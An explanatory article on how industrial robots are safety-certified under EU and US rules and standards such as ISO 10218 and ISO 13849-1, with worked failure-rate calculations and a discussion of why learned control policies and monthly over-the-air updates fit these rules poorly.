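# Why safety certification for robots does not carry over to software sent to machines worldwide

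## How does a robot get certified today?

Robot safety certification is the usual name for the steps by which a manufacturer shows that a robot is safe enough to sell, and the people who install and use it show that it is safe enough to switch on. The steps come from the law and engineering standards for machinery, which also cover saws, presses and conveyors. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an explainer from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that can move along three or more axes, which in practice mostly means an arm. The Unimate, shown to the public in 1961, was used in a General Motors die-casting plant, and experts still write the main robot standards for factories.

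"Certification" is a loose word here. For an ordinary robot in the European Union, a company assesses its own product, writes up the evidence and signs a declaration, and no outside examiner has to look at the machine. Outside bodies are involved only for a short list of products, some of which matter a good deal for robots. The Machinery Directive of 2006 is the governing law until 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. The procedure for a plain robot arm is much the same under both.

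### The risk assessment

Before anyone builds a robot arm that lifts boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on pallets, the designer has to work out how it could hurt somebody. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as the swinging arm or a box that slips from the gripper. Risk combines how likely an injury is with how bad it would be.

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer first defines the limits of the machine, meaning its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, the designer must plan for a worker who reaches in to straighten a crooked box without stopping the arm. The manufacturer then identifies each hazard, estimates its risk, and decides whether the risk needs reducing. The process is iterative because a safety measure can create a new hazard, such as a gate that keeps people out but can crush a hand.

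The designer must first try to remove the hazard, for instance with a slower or lighter arm. Fences, light curtains and other protective measures deal with whatever hazard remains. Warnings, training and protective equipment come last, and a manufacturer may not use a warning label in place of a fence it could have built.

Many protective measures depend on safety functions, which are functions of the control system whose failure would raise a risk. For example, a light curtain might cover the opening where the boxes arrive. When a person breaks the beam, a sensor detects it, a logic unit processes the signal, and switches cut the power to the motors. This whole chain is one safety function, and its failure is dangerous because workers come to rely on it. Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making such functions reliable enough for the risk they control. Engineers grade that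 reliability by performance level (PL), from a (lowest) to e (highest), and calculate the grade largely from the failure rates of the parts and the way the circuit connects them.

A stop of this kind is meant to put the machine into a safe state, in which it can do no harm. For most machines, that means standing still with the power off. But cutting all power can be unsafe even with a simple arm, because a suction gripper that loses power will drop its box. The Regulation therefore requires that nothing the machine holds may fall or fly out, so the designer may have to keep the suction running after the motors stop.

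### The layers of standards

The law states aims and leaves the engineering to standards. *Industrial robots* (DGUV, 2015), a guide from the German accident insurers for companies that use robots, explains the three layers of these standards. The top layer is a single general "A-type" standard, ISO 12100, which sets out how to assess the risks of any machine. "B-type" standards, the second layer, cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard across many machines. They include ISO 13849-1, which defines the performance levels, and IEC 62061, which does a similar job for control systems with a different scale, the safety integrity level (SIL). "C-type" standards, the third layer, cover particular kinds of machine. The C-type standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, with Part 1 for the robot itself and Part 2 for the installation around it. Where a C-type standard departs from the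 more general ones, the C-type standard prevails.

These standards are voluntary, but nearly every manufacturer uses them because of a legal rule called the presumption of conformity. Once the European Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer who doesn't use the standard has to show from first principles that the machine is just as safe. The presumption is narrower for the more general standards. Britain keeps the same three types in its machinery rules, and the UK government (2026) notes that a B-type standard confers the presumption only when a C-type standard or the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows that its solution is adequate.

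The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) added the current edition of ISO 10218 to the old Directive's list of recognised standards in September 2026, and repeals the whole list on 20 January 2027. The new Regulation needs its own list. In April 2026 the Commission expected to publish the first entries in the third quarter of the year, according to CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report from the European construction equipment industry. The Commission planned to list standards with restrictions where they fall short of the new requirements, including the requirements on cybersecurity, autonomous behaviour and safety functions that use AI.

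### Who does what

Robot makers mostly sell an arm and its controller, without the fence and gripper that the arm needs before it can do a job. ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, therefore treats the robot in Part 1 as an "incomplete machine", and EU law has a matching category, partly completed machinery. The maker assesses the risks of the arm itself, compiles a technical file, and supplies assembly instructions with a "declaration of incorporation". The declaration covers only the requirements that the arm can meet before someone builds it into a complete machine.

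The integrator, the firm that turns the arm into a working installation at a customer's site, has the larger share of the responsibility. It chooses the gripper, decides where the fence goes, assesses the risks of the whole installation and tests it. This makes the integrator the legal manufacturer of a complete machine. It must therefore carry out the conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets the legal safety requirements. It then signs the EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the installation before its first use. It must keep the technical file for at least ten years. A company that builds a robot cell for its own factory has the same duties.

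Some connected machines must be assessed together. DGUV gives the example of a robot that feeds a press. A technician cannot safely adjust the press unless the robot is also in a safe state, so the two count as one assembly, and whoever links them must assess the connection and issue a declaration for the whole. If machines only pass parts to each other and neither creates a danger at the other, they keep their separate declarations.

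The employer's duties come from a different branch of law. Product rules are the same throughout the EU, while workplace rules are minimum standards that each member state may tighten. If the safety of work equipment depends on how it is installed, the EU's directive on work equipment requires the employer to have a competent person inspect it after installation and before first use, and again when it moves to a new site.

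A notified body, an independent organisation authorised under EU law to carry out conformity assessments, takes part only when the product is on a list in the European Union's Regulation. There are three cases:

- **Products not on the list.** The manufacturer assesses the product and declares conformity itself. Robots and robot cells as such fall here.
- **Part B of the list.** The manufacturer may declare conformity itself only if it has built the product to recognised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Part B includes devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions, and most robot cells contain both.
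- **Part A.** A notified body is compulsory. It may examine a specimen of the design, approve and supervise the manufacturer's quality system, or verify a single unit.

Under Part B, a manufacturer must use a notified body unless it has fully applied standards that cover all relevant requirements, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission. A maker of light curtains could therefore lose the right to self-declare because the available standard does not cover the Regulation's new cybersecurity requirements, even if the light curtain itself has not changed.

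The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises Part A as six categories. Four are traditional, such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety components, and systems embedded in machinery, that ensure safety functions through machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Machine-learning software therefore falls under these two categories only if it ensures a safety function. Software that learns to recognise people and stop the arm for them can qualify, but software that learns which box to lift next does not, provided that something else stops the arm.

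"Self-evolving" is harder to define. It is debatable whether the term covers a system that learned everything before it left the factory and does not change by itself afterwards. The Commission is writing a non-binding guide to the Regulation that could help. In November 2026, IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from a firm that sells software for CE marking, reported that the drafters had not yet fully approved the text on AI safety functions. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, explains that a July 2026 amendment exempts machinery from the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

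Accident records give some reason to think the arrangement works for the kinds of machines it developed alongside. Between 2005 and 2012, the number of robot systems in Germany rose from about 126,000 to about 162,000, while DGUV's count of accidents involving them tended to fall. The count includes some other automatic handling machines, and accidents also fell in other industries, so one cannot credit the robot rules with the whole improvement.

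### What changed in ISO 10218 in 2025

The current edition of the robot standard replaced one from 2011. Experts from more than 20 countries spent close to eight years on it, and Part 2 is three times as long as before, according to *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) by IDEC, a maker of industrial controls.

Much of the growth concerns safety functions. Under the old edition nearly every safety function of a robot had to reach PL d with a "category 3" circuit, in effect two channels, so that one fault would not disable the function. Matthias Umbreit, a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the new edition largely drops this blanket rule. It lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot installation and gives each a default level. These are four of them:

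| Safety function | What it must achieve | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all hazardous machine functions | PL c or SIL 1 |
| Protective stop | End the hazardous functions that the protective devices guard against | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Enabling function | Trigger a protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | Hold the speed to a set limit, at most 250 mm per second | PL d or SIL 2 |

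The red emergency button gets the lowest grade in the table, probably because it is a backup that depends on someone pressing it, whereas the protective stop has to work by itself each time a person comes too close. A designer can depart from the default, but only after a more thorough risk assessment with more paperwork.

The new edition also sorts robots into two classes by their mass, force and speed. Class I covers arms too weak to pose a significant hazard, and PL b is usually enough for their safety functions. Class II covers the rest, which is most industrial robots. Before 2025, a small tabletop arm had to meet the same requirements as one that lifts car bodies.

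A third change concerns collaborative robots, which share a space with people, often without a fence. Their rules used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, but are now part of ISO 10218. IBF Solutions describes three ways for people and robots to work together: a person may guide the arm by hand, the robot may track how far away people are and slow down or stop accordingly, or the robot may be allowed to touch people within limits on force and pressure. The standard distinguishes contact that traps a body part from contact that only pushes it aside, because a trapped hand cannot move away.

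The revised ISO 10218 also covers cybersecurity for the first time. The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes this coverage as limited to what affects the safety of industrial robots. The standard therefore covers an intruder who can raise a robot's speed limit over the network, but not one who only copies production data.

Part 1 of the standard still excludes consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, and medical robots. When an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, ISO also excludes the hazards of driving, so manufacturers must find guidance on those elsewhere. In the United States, for example, ANSI offers a separate standard for industrial mobile robots.

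### The United States

American companies work from almost the same standard. The Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a trade group, publishes it as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the national adoption of both parts of ISO 10218. But the United States has no counterpart to the CE mark for machinery, and no federal agency has to approve an industrial robot before sale. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or regulation makes it binding.

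The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 makes employers responsible for keeping workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. Inspectors can use an industry standard as evidence that a hazard was well known and that a remedy existed, so even a voluntary standard has some force after an accident.

This may be why the American version has a third part. ISO's standards do not address users' duties, according to Robotics 24/7's *A3 releases Part 3 of ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025 Robot Safety Standard*, and American and Canadian experts wrote Part 3 to fill that gap. It sets out what users must do to keep robot cells safe once they are installed and running (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). So a European integrator signs for the installation before anyone uses it, while an American employer is mainly responsible for what happens on its own premises.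 A maker that sells in both places has to deal with both systems, and with others elsewhere.

### The software, and how it changes

A modern robot runs several layers of software. Programs in the motor drives regulate the current to each joint many times a second. Above them, a motion controller calculates how the joints must turn to move the gripper to a given point. Perception software turns camera images into the positions of boxes, and task software picks the next job, often on instructions from a server that directs many robots. The safety functions usually run on a safety controller, which has its own software and is either a separate device or a protected part of the main controller.

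Technicians programmed older robot arms to repeat a series of positions. Many newer robots use a learned policy, which is control software trained on data rather than written as rules by hand. The policy is typically a neural network that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs the next small movement. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network does well on recorded demonstrations or in simulation. To change how the robot behaves, the maker trains the network further and ships a new file of weights.

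Engineers cannot read a file of neural network weights the way they read a program. Under the European Union's Regulation, authorities may demand a machine's source code or programming logic when they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as written in a programming language and "understandable to humans". A list of weights hardly meets that definition, so an inspector who wants to know what the network will do has to rely mostly on tests.

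New software now commonly arrives as an over-the-air update, sent over a network without a technician's visit. The maker builds a version, tests it, signs it with a cryptographic key and places it on a server. Each robot downloads the file, checks the signature to confirm it is genuine, and installs it during a pause in the work. The robot then restarts and reports which version it is running. Many systems keep the previous version so they can go back to it. The integrator who signed the declaration of conformity need not be involved, and the employer may do no more than agree to a time.

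The Regulation counts software that fulfils a safety function as a safety component if it is sold separately. A machine must be able to identify at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any change to its software. The control system must also log the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale and keep each record for five years after the upload. Investigators can use these records. Whether an update also requires a new conformity assessment depends on a separate legal test, "substantial modification".

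Suppose a company's fleet, meaning all the robots that receive its software, consists of 10,000 warehouse robots with arms in 40 countries, an average of 250 per country. Each robot runs 10 hours a day, so the fleet accumulates 100,000 robot-hours daily. The company updates every robot once a month, so each version of the software runs for about 3 million robot-hours before the next replaces it. Integrators and employers assessed the robots at each site, taking into account the gripper, the floor plan and the local workforce, but nobody repeats those assessments when the monthly update changes the software on all 10,000 robots.

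## How is the risk of a dangerous failure calculated, and where does software fit?

An integrator's technical file includes a calculation of how often each safety function will fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if the arm keeps moving when it should stop. If a fault stops the arm for no reason, the company loses some production but nobody gets hurt. The integrator works out how reliable the safety function needs to be, then checks whether its parts make it that reliable. ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines the performance levels, gives a method for both steps.

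### Choosing the required level

The designer judges the severity of the possible harm, people's exposure to the hazard and their chance of avoiding harm, as if the safety function did not exist. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), a guide from the German accident insurers' research institute, explains how to make each judgement.

An injury counts as slight if it normally heals and as serious if it is irreversible or fatal. Exposure counts as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Avoidance depends on whether a person could notice the danger and get out of the way, which is realistic with a slow arm but hardly possible with a fast one. The designer may not assume that the control system will help the person escape, because it may be what has failed.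 For example, rollers that normally turn away from a worker's hand could reverse after a fault and pull it in.

These judgements lead to a required level, and each level corresponds to a band of PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour:

| Level | When the designer must choose it | PFH (per hour) | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Slight injury, rare exposure, avoidable | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
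| b | Slight injury, and either frequent exposure or hard to avoid | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | Slight injury, frequent exposure and hard to avoid; or serious injury, rare exposure and avoidable | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | Serious injury, and either frequent exposure or hard to avoid | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | Serious injury, frequent exposure and hard to avoid | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

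A fast palletising arm can kill, and a worker has little chance of dodging it. If boxes jam a few times per shift, exposure is rare and the protective stop needs PL d, which is also the default in ISO 10218. If someone has to clear a jam every ten minutes, the stop needs PL e. The required level therefore depends partly on software that has no safety function. An update that makes the gripper drop more boxes will bring people into the cell more often, which can raise the required level even if the light curtain is unchanged.

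The designer may lower the requirement by one level if a hazardous event is improbable. The designer can show this with a good accident record on comparable machines that have the same risks and safeguards, though the level must not fall below that of those machines. The reliability of the ordinary control system can also be used as evidence, but Hauke and colleagues warn that errors in its software can also cause hazardous events. Accident records from before a software update are weaker evidence if the update changed how the robot moves.

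### From failure rates to PFH

The designer then looks up how often each hardware part fails dangerously. Manufacturers usually state this as a mean time to dangerous failure, and the failure rate is its reciprocal. For example, a part with a mean time of 100 years fails at a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The mean is an average over many identical parts and does not predict when any one of them will fail. If the data do not separate dangerous failures from harmless ones, the designer assumes that half are dangerous.

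Some parts wear out with use, such as contactors, the heavy switches that cut power to the motors. Their makers state a number of switching cycles instead of a time. In a worked example of a paper-cutting guillotine, Hauke and colleagues calculate a mean time to dangerous failure of 232 years for contactors that switch 86,400 times a year. Switching twice as often would halve that time.

If the parts form a single chain, any one of them can break it, so the designer adds their failure rates. A second channel that can stop the machine by itself makes a dangerous failure much less likely. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours, and an automatic test checks both every 24 hours. The stop then fails only if one channel fails and the other fails before the next test. Either channel can fail first, and the next test is on average 12 hours away, so the frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁶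 × 10⁻⁶ × 12, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

Real designs are nowhere near that good, partly because tests miss some failures. Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures that the tests detect. ISO 13849-1 calls it low from 60 percent, medium from 90 percent and high from 99 percent. For example, the contacts of a contactor can weld together, so it no longer cuts the power. If an auxiliary contact moves with the main ones, the controller can detect that they are stuck, and the designer may claim 99 percent coverage. Detection only counts if the machine then reaches a safe state in time. A failure that the tests miss can remain in one channel for years, until the other channel fails too.

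A single event, such as an overheated cabinet or a voltage surge, can also disable both channels. Engineers account for these common-cause failures with the beta factor, the fraction of one channel's dangerous failure rate that affects both channels together. With a beta factor of 2 percent, the channels in the example fail together at a rate of 0.02 × 10⁻⁶, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 800 times the rate of two separate failures. At 10 percent, the rate would be 10⁻⁷ per hour, no better than a single channel whose tests catch 90 percent of its dangerous failures. This is consistent with what Hauke and colleagues concluded, that a beta factor of 10 percent or more removes almost all the benefit of redundancy.

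Designers can rarely measure the beta factor, so ISO 13849-1 provides a checklist of eight countermeasures worth 100 points. Separating the two channels' wiring earns 15 points, using different technologies in them earns 20, and protecting them against dirt and electromagnetic interference earns 25. A design with at least 65 points passes, and the standard's simplified method then assumes a beta factor of 2 percent. The guillotine in the worked example scores exactly 65 without any points for different technologies. The checklist is mostly about heat, dirt and electricity, and two channels that run the same program could pass it.

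### One safety stop, worked through

Suppose the palletising cell has a safety stop made of three parts: a light curtain with a PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁸, a safety controller with 1 × 10⁻⁸ and a pair of contactors with 5 × 10⁻⁸. Each figure already takes into account the redundancy, the tests and the common-cause failures within that part. The integrator therefore only has to add them:

2 × 10⁻⁸ + 1 × 10⁻⁸ + 5 × 10⁻⁸ = 8 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

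The total is in the PL e band and corresponds to one dangerous failure in 12.5 million hours, or about 1,400 years of continuous running. The contactors account for more than half of the total. The 10,000 robots in the fleet described earlier together run 100,000 hours a day, so if they all had this stop, one stop would fail dangerously about every 125 days. Nobody would notice the failure until someone walked into that robot's cell.

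To be rated PL e, the stop needs more than a total failure rate in the right band. Its level can be no higher than the lowest level of any of its parts, so a stop with a PL d light curtain can reach at most PL d, however small the sum. This limit exists because a part's level also depends on how well its maker guarded against design and software mistakes, which the failure rates leave out. The architecture also limits the level. Under the standard's categories, which describe how a circuit behaves when something breaks, a single channel can reach at most PL d, even with automatic tests. Adding parts can also lower the level. Two PL e parts with a PFH of 6 × 10⁻⁸ each add up to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is PL d.

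Messages between the parts can also be lost, delayed or corrupted. Designers of safety networks treat the cable and the ordinary network equipment as unreliable, and have the devices at each end check for these errors. Undetected errors may account for no more than 1 percent of the permitted PFH.

Hauke and colleagues describe the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1. The current edition dates from 2023, and a draft of its companion standard (ISO, 2026) still relies mostly on the simplified method for estimating the performance level. Engineers who want a more exact figure can use ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating PFH with Markov models. These models assume the circuit moves at constant rates between states such as "both channels work" and "one has failed". ISO leaves users to check that constant rates describe their system reasonably well.

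### Why the sum leaves out the code

The safety controller's 1 × 10⁻⁸ covers its electronics but not mistakes in its program. An engineer could load a much worse program, and the total for the stop would still be 8 × 10⁻⁸.

The calculation works for random failures, which are hardware breakdowns that occur by chance at a measurable rate. Contacts burn and chips age, and a maker that has sold a million contactors can estimate how many will fail next year. Code does not wear out. A mistake in it is a systematic fault, which produces the same failure whenever the triggering conditions recur.

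For example, suppose a safety controller ignores the light curtain for a fifth of a second whenever the operator switches from manual to automatic mode. The cell may run for ten years before someone steps through the beam at that moment. The electronics are working correctly when it happens, and a new controller with the same program would fail in the same way. A second channel running a copy of the program doesn't help, because both channels would fail together, so the beta factor for this fault is in effect 100 percent. Every other robot with that version of the program has the fault too.

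Hardware can also have systematic faults, such as a valve unsuited to the oil that flows through it, but all software faults are systematic. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines in ordinary software and two or three in well-written software. At the better rate, a 20,000-line program would contain 40 to 60 errors. Most of them may never matter, but a long record without failures offers only limited reassurance because a fault can stay hidden until someone modifies the program or uses the machine differently.

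Software can be said to have a failure rate in practice, but that rate holds only for one version of the software and one pattern of use. People walk into the cell at more or less random times, so they will hit the bad fifth of a second with some average frequency, which one could estimate from enough testing. IEC 61508-3, the general standard for safety software from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), includes probabilistic testing among its techniques. However, a site where operators switch modes 50 times a day has a different rate from one where they do so once a week, and the next version of the software needs a new estimate.

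### What the standards require of software

ISO 13849-1 therefore regulates how developers write software instead of setting a PFH target for it. It requires a process called the "V-model", named for the shape of its diagram. On the way down the V, developers specify what the software must do, divide it into modules, design each module and write the code. On the way up, they test each module, test the complete program on the real hardware, and validate it by checking it against the original specification. At each step, someone checks the work against the step before.

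The checks get stricter as the required level rises. For PL c, a programmer may write the specification and have a colleague review it. For PL e, Hauke and colleagues suggest that the project manager write it and that someone more independent, such as the head of hardware, join the review. At the low levels, it is enough to review the code by reading it. At PL d and e, developers should also trace how data and control pass through the program, to make sure, for example, that a signal from an ordinary controller can never override one from the light curtain.

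The requirements also depend on the programming language. Integrators mostly program safety controllers in simple graphical languages, by connecting ready-made, tested blocks. Developers who use a general language such as C face tougher requirements, and at PL e the standard refers them to IEC 61508-3, which lists techniques in long tables. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, goes through these tables one by one. The techniques include limits on pointers, interrupts and recursion, all of which make a program harder to follow, and tests that run every statement and every branch of the code. Developers must also be able to trace each safety requirement to the code and tests that fulfil it, and trace the code back to a requirement.

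After a change, the developers carry out an impact analysis to find which parts of the program and which safety functions it could affect. They then return to the point in the V where the change occurred. If they changed only the code, they repeat the module tests, the integration tests and the validation. If they changed the specification, they also have it reviewed again. They must record which version runs on which controller. A small fix to a well-structured program can take fairly little work, because the analysis shows that most modules are unaffected.

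Developers can also write a different program for each of the two channels, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to be in the other. If the programs differ enough in specification, design and code, ISO 13849-1 accepts software developed to PL d rules in a PL e function.

It is hard to say how well this process works. The steps are sensible, and many of them catch the kinds of mistakes that programmers are known to make. But the requirements rest on engineering judgement, and no calculation in the standard shows that software written to the PL e rules fails ten times less often than software written to the PL d rules. Since there is no calculated failure rate for the software, an inspector can only check whether its developers followed the process.

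### Why a learned policy fits badly

The V-model starts from a written specification, and a learned policy does not have one in the usual sense. A programmer can write "stop if the beam is broken" and point to the lines of code that do it, but a developer who trains a network to recognise people supplies thousands of labelled images instead. According to the text published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, the choice of training data replaces the specification, so there are no individual statements to trace. One of its examples is the requirement to detect every pedestrian on a road. Specifying this precisely would require listing all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

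Engineers also cannot trace a failure back to its cause in a file of weights, the way they can find the program instruction that made a conventional robot reach too far.

The tests are also much less informative for neural networks. In ordinary code, a branch usually corresponds to a case that somebody thought of, so testing every branch covers all those cases. Neural networks typically have no such branches. A single image may run every line of the network's code, which gives a perfect coverage score but almost no information about how the network will handle the next image. The technical report describes the rules on programming languages and coding as usable for the software libraries that run a network, but "very difficult" to apply to the network itself. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can also be harder to apply to a network, and its results are less informative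 than they are for ordinary code.

Frequent updates affect impact analysis most. If the maker retrains the palletising policy because it keeps dropping shiny boxes, every weight may change a little. The network may have no separate part for cardboard boxes that the developers could show to be unaffected. TR 5469 makes a related point about safety measures. Engineers normally design measures that do not interfere with each other and test each one separately, but with a network, extra training data meant to reduce one risk can weaken the protection against another. The developers therefore have to test the whole policy again.

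TR 5469 still counts impact analysis as applicable to AI. It recommends that developers write a protocol from the start that sets out what they will do whenever the model changes. This is sensible advice, but a protocol doesn't make the analysis more informative.

Paul Yu, an engineer who sits on several standards committees, argues in Intertek's *Bridging the gap between traditional mechanical design and modern machine behaviour* (2025) that ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 do not suit models that adjust themselves on live data. A policy that stays fixed between monthly updates is easier to assess because testers at least have a definite version to examine.

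Learned policies also still need work as industrial products. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, assessed 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. A language model helped with the scoring, and the researchers compared its decisions with those of experts. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria. The criteria cover much more than safety, including cost and speed, so a low score does not mean that a model is dangerous, but it suggests that few developers have designed these models to be audited.

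### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

TR 5469 is the main attempt so far to connect functional safety with AI. It sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety functions. Applied to the palletising cell, its levels look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside a safety function | A network recognises people and stops the arm |
| B | Helps engineers develop a safety function | A tool generates part of the safety controller's program |
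| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A policy changes how often people trigger the stop |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A policy picks boxes and has no influence on the stop |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under the existing standards. For Class II, they need additional methods, such as extra testing. For Class III, nobody yet knows a set of methods that would reduce the risk enough. At level D, the existing standards suffice for every class. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows software that keeps learning during operation.

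Most robot makers would presumably want their policies at level D, but the boundary with level C is less clear than the table suggests. The Bureau of Indian Standards text's example of an indirect effect is a change in the demand rate, which is how often something triggers the safety function. A policy that drops more boxes would raise that rate, and more frequent stops wear out the contactors sooner. In a single-channel design, the automatic test should normally run at least 100 times as often as people trigger the stop, so an update that causes more stops could also make the tests too infrequent.

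The scheme does not rule out neural networks at level A. TR 5469 gives the example of a car that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians in camera images, and it places the network in Class II. The developers compensate for the missing specification by defining how many training images they need, in what weather and on which roads. Two people might label each image independently, and a third might check a random 10 percent. These checks are roughly the equivalent of code reviews for data, and like code reviews, they do not produce a PFH.

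A second example is a warehouse robot that receives tasks and updates wirelessly. Its protective stop uses machine learning, but its emergency stop and speed limit do not. The example assumes that the software receiving the updates is isolated from the safety functions.

ISO/IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024, according to the catalogue entry for *Artificial intelligence* (2024). As a technical report, it offers information and sets no requirements, so manufacturers cannot claim to comply with it as they can with ISO 13849-1.

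Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. ISO/IEC registered Part 1 as a new project in May 2024. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements to be used with the existing functional-safety standards. The requirements cover AI inside safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, and AI tools for designing and checking safety functions. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI. Part 3 contains examples.

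The series was still unfinished in spring 2026. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC, and DIN still listed Part 1 as a project in May. Until the requirements are published, a manufacturer that wants to use a learned network in a safety function has to make its own case that the network is safe enough and, where the law requires a notified body, persuade that body.

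## Why do the rules depend on a known site and on failures that people can see?

An integrator can calculate how reliable a safety stop is without visiting the site. But the safety of a palletising cell also depends on where the light curtain stands, what the gripper carries and who walks past, so machinery rules rely on someone inspecting the site. They also rely on people noticing if the machine misbehaves later. These assumptions suit a factory, but they are less suited to a robot that gets new software every month and hardly suited at all to a robot in a private home.

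### The known site

A risk assessment under the current edition of ISO 12100 (ISO, 2010) starts with the limits of the machine, which are limits of use, space and time. The use limits describe the job and the people who may do it, such as trained adults. The space limits cover how far the arm reaches and how much room people need around it, and the time limits cover how long the parts last and how often they need servicing. If the designer assumed boxes of up to 20 kilograms, the assessment does not cover a 30-kilogram box.

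Time limits suit software poorly. A brake may last ten years, but if a program is updated monthly, each version lasts about a month, while the site assessment stays in force for years. ISO's *Safety of machinery — General principles for design* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, keeps the same kinds of limits but adds a subclause on remote software updates. The draft also distinguishes the risk left after the designer's measures from the risk left after the user has acted too. Workers face the second risk, which depends partly on what the employer does at the site.

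For robots, the integrator does most of the work at the site. ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to Part 2 of ISO 10218 that the hazards of robots are well known but their sources are often unique to each application, so no standard can list them all. Two robots that do the same sort of job can pose different risks. ISO's example is an arm that handles a small hot bolt and one that handles a large box of paper tissues.

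The 2025 edition puts more weight on the site than the old one did. Its requirements apply to the "robot application", which includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the arm. It also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because an integrator can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot by itself. An arm that can safely touch people while holding a sponge may injure them while holding a knife. By the same reasoning, an update that replaces the task program changes part of what the integrator validated.

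Before handing over the cell, the integrator checks conditions such as lighting and power supply, tests the guards and protective devices, and verifies the settings of the safety functions. If the robot may touch people, the integrator also checks that the force and pressure of contact stay within limits.

The light curtain is an example of why this has to happen on site. It must stand far enough from the arm that a person who breaks the beam cannot reach the arm before it stops. Engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the arm stops 0.5 seconds after the beam breaks, the curtain must be at least 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for a hand reaching through. If an update makes the arm swing faster, so that it needs 0.7 seconds to stop, the distance should be 1.12 metres, but the curtain is still at 0.8. The integrator will have allowed for this if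 they measured the stopping time at the arm's top speed with its heaviest load, but not if they measured it at the speed the job needed at the time.

A known site does not need a fence. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* describes a robot cell as the result of applying Part 2, whether the integrator protects people with a fence, scanners or the robot's own safety functions.

After the handover, the employer decides who may enter the cell, trains them and arranges inspections. In the United States, A3's *American National Standard for Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026) has a part for users that covers managing changes to the robot application and its operating environment. A warehouse manager can do this for a new row of shelves, but depends on what the maker discloses to do it for a software update that arrived overnight.

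Advice after accidents is also often about the site and needs someone there to follow it. Claims Journal's *NIOSH: Robots that Work Alongside Humans Bring New Safety Hazards* (2019) lists the recommendations that followed a robot death in Washington State. People should stay outside the risk zone until the machine is in emergency stop or has no power. Employers should consider proximity alarms and a spotter, and should train operators to keep watching for hazards and redraw the risk zone.

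This division of labour is sensible because the integrator knows whether an arm will stack tissue boxes or load a furnace, and its maker does not. But some people in the industry think the standards tie safety too closely to the cell. In *Rethinking robotic safety*, Sharif (2026) argues that the standards assume predictable, programmed movements whose worst case can be written down in advance. Sharif would replace the fixed cage with a virtual one that changes in real time as the robot and people move.

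The criticism is partly fair, since a learned policy can move in ways that no integrator saw during the assessment. However, ISO 10218 already allows a moving boundary, since it lets a robot slow down or stop depending on how close people are. Sharif also founded a robot-safety company, 3Laws, and has an interest in the alternative. An update could also change a cage that exists only in software.

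### The visible failure

When a robot arm in a factory jerks or drops its load, people usually see it. An operator presses stop, and a technician looks for the cause before anyone restarts the cell. If someone was hurt, inspectors may also investigate, and their findings can end up in warnings, training and eventually standards. ISO bases the principles of ISO 12100 on experience with how machines are designed and used, and with incidents and accidents.

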